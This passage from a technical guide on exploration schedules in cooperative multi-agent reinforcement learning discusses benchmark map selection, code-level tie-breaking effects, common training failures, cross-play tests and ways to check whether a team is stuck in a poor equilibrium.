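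The choice of maps can also change the result. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original data for 14 maps, on which QMIX clearly beat VDN. On a plausible selection of six of these maps, the two methods' final performance did not differ, and VDN learned faster. The designer should therefore choose the tasks before seeing any results, preferably tasks on which agents trained with the first schedule win some battles but not nearly all.

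Newer versions of the SMAC benchmark leave algorithms more room to improve. SMACv2 randomises starting positions and unit types, and SMAC-Hard addresses the original's small variety of opponents, to which *MARPO* (2025) attributes overfitting.

Differences in code can change the result of a comparison even on a harder task. On the larger predator–prey grid, Atif and colleagues found that which algorithm looked better depended on the rule for choosing between equally rated actions. Independent learners took the first such action in the list, while central learners picked one at random. When both picked at random, the algorithm that did better changed in four of six settings. The agents had already passed a check against random opponents, but most of their moves were still choices between actions they had never tried.

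### Four common failures

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents agree early on a safe outcome | Random partners made the better action look bad, or the team rarely tried it | Count attempts at the better joint action; start the team on it and see whether it stays |
| Performance collapses after a long decay | Old random play fills the replay memory, or the network can't represent the results | Repeat with a smaller memory; repeat with a less restricted network |
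| Training goes well, but greedy play is poor | Agents rely on random moves to succeed or to break deadlocks | Test the same policies at ε = 0, 0.01 and 0.05 |
| Agents succeed only with the partners they trained with | The team learned arbitrary conventions | Mix agents from separately trained teams |

An apparent collapse after a long decay may be a delay. If the memory holds 5,000 episodes of 50 steps, data collected during an 800,000-step decay stays in it until step 1,050,000. A team that starts improving after that point needed more time, but one that improves and then gets worse has a different problem. Hu and colleagues saw QMIX collapse with a decay of 1 million steps, so the longest of the six schedules needs particular attention.

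The third symptom can arise when two robots meet in a narrow aisle and each waits for the other to move. During training, a random step soon separates them, but without exploration they wait forever. If the return rises when ε goes from 0 to 0.01, the designer should look for such deadlocks before changing the schedule.

The last check compares how agents perform with the partners they trained with (self-play) and with agents from another training run (cross-play). With ten agents, a designer can combine five from one team with five from another. On some layouts of *OvercookedV2* (2025), a cooperative cooking game, agents scored highly in self-play, but most cross-play pairs did poorly or failed completely. Varying the starting states during training greatly reduced this gap. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), by contrast, cross-play closely matched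 self-play across five seeds.

Agents trained from different seeds seem to be enough for this test. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained agents for a cooperative card game with 11 variants of the same algorithm. Agents from different variants scored 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from different runs of one variant. A poor cross-play score matters only if the agents will work with new partners, because a team that stays together can keep its arbitrary conventions.

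### Raising exploration again

When the test return stops rising, the team may have found the best policy or may be stuck in a poor equilibrium. To look for a better policy, the designer can save the team at step 1.2 million and continue training two copies. One copy keeps ε at the floor of 0.05. The other explores at ε = 0.5 for 50,000 steps, then returns to 0.05 over another 50,000. During those 100,000 steps, the second copy should try a given three-agent deviation about eight times, while the copy at the floor has about a 1% chance of trying it even once.

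Data from the burst stays in the replay memory until step 1.55 million, so the designer should compare the two copies after that step, with exploration turned off. Both copies start from the same trained team, which removes most of the differences between runs, but the designer should still repeat the test from several saved teams.

If the copy with the burst consistently ends higher, the original team was stuck. If both end at the same level, the test is inconclusive, because heavy exploration can lead agents back to the same safe outcome. If the copy with the burst ends lower, it may have lost good coordination, and the designer should keep the saved team. Leonardos and Piliouras found that the outcome depends on the whole path of exploration, which is why all three results are possible.

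A full restart, with new networks and a new seed, tests whether the first run was unlucky. If an outcome occurs in one run in five, there is still about an 11% chance that it won't appear in any of ten restarts. If every restart reaches the same return, the schedule may be leading every team to the same poor equilibrium.

A designer can test a candidate for a better joint action by making all the agents take it for a while, training them on the results and then letting them choose with exploration at its floor. This would work in the climbing game, where a pair can stay on A but doesn't reach it from random play. If the ten agents stay with the new joint action and get more reward, they failed to find it under the original schedule, so a longer decay or coordinated exploration may help. If they abandon it although it gives more reward in greedy tests, a lower floor or a different learning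 method is more likely to help.
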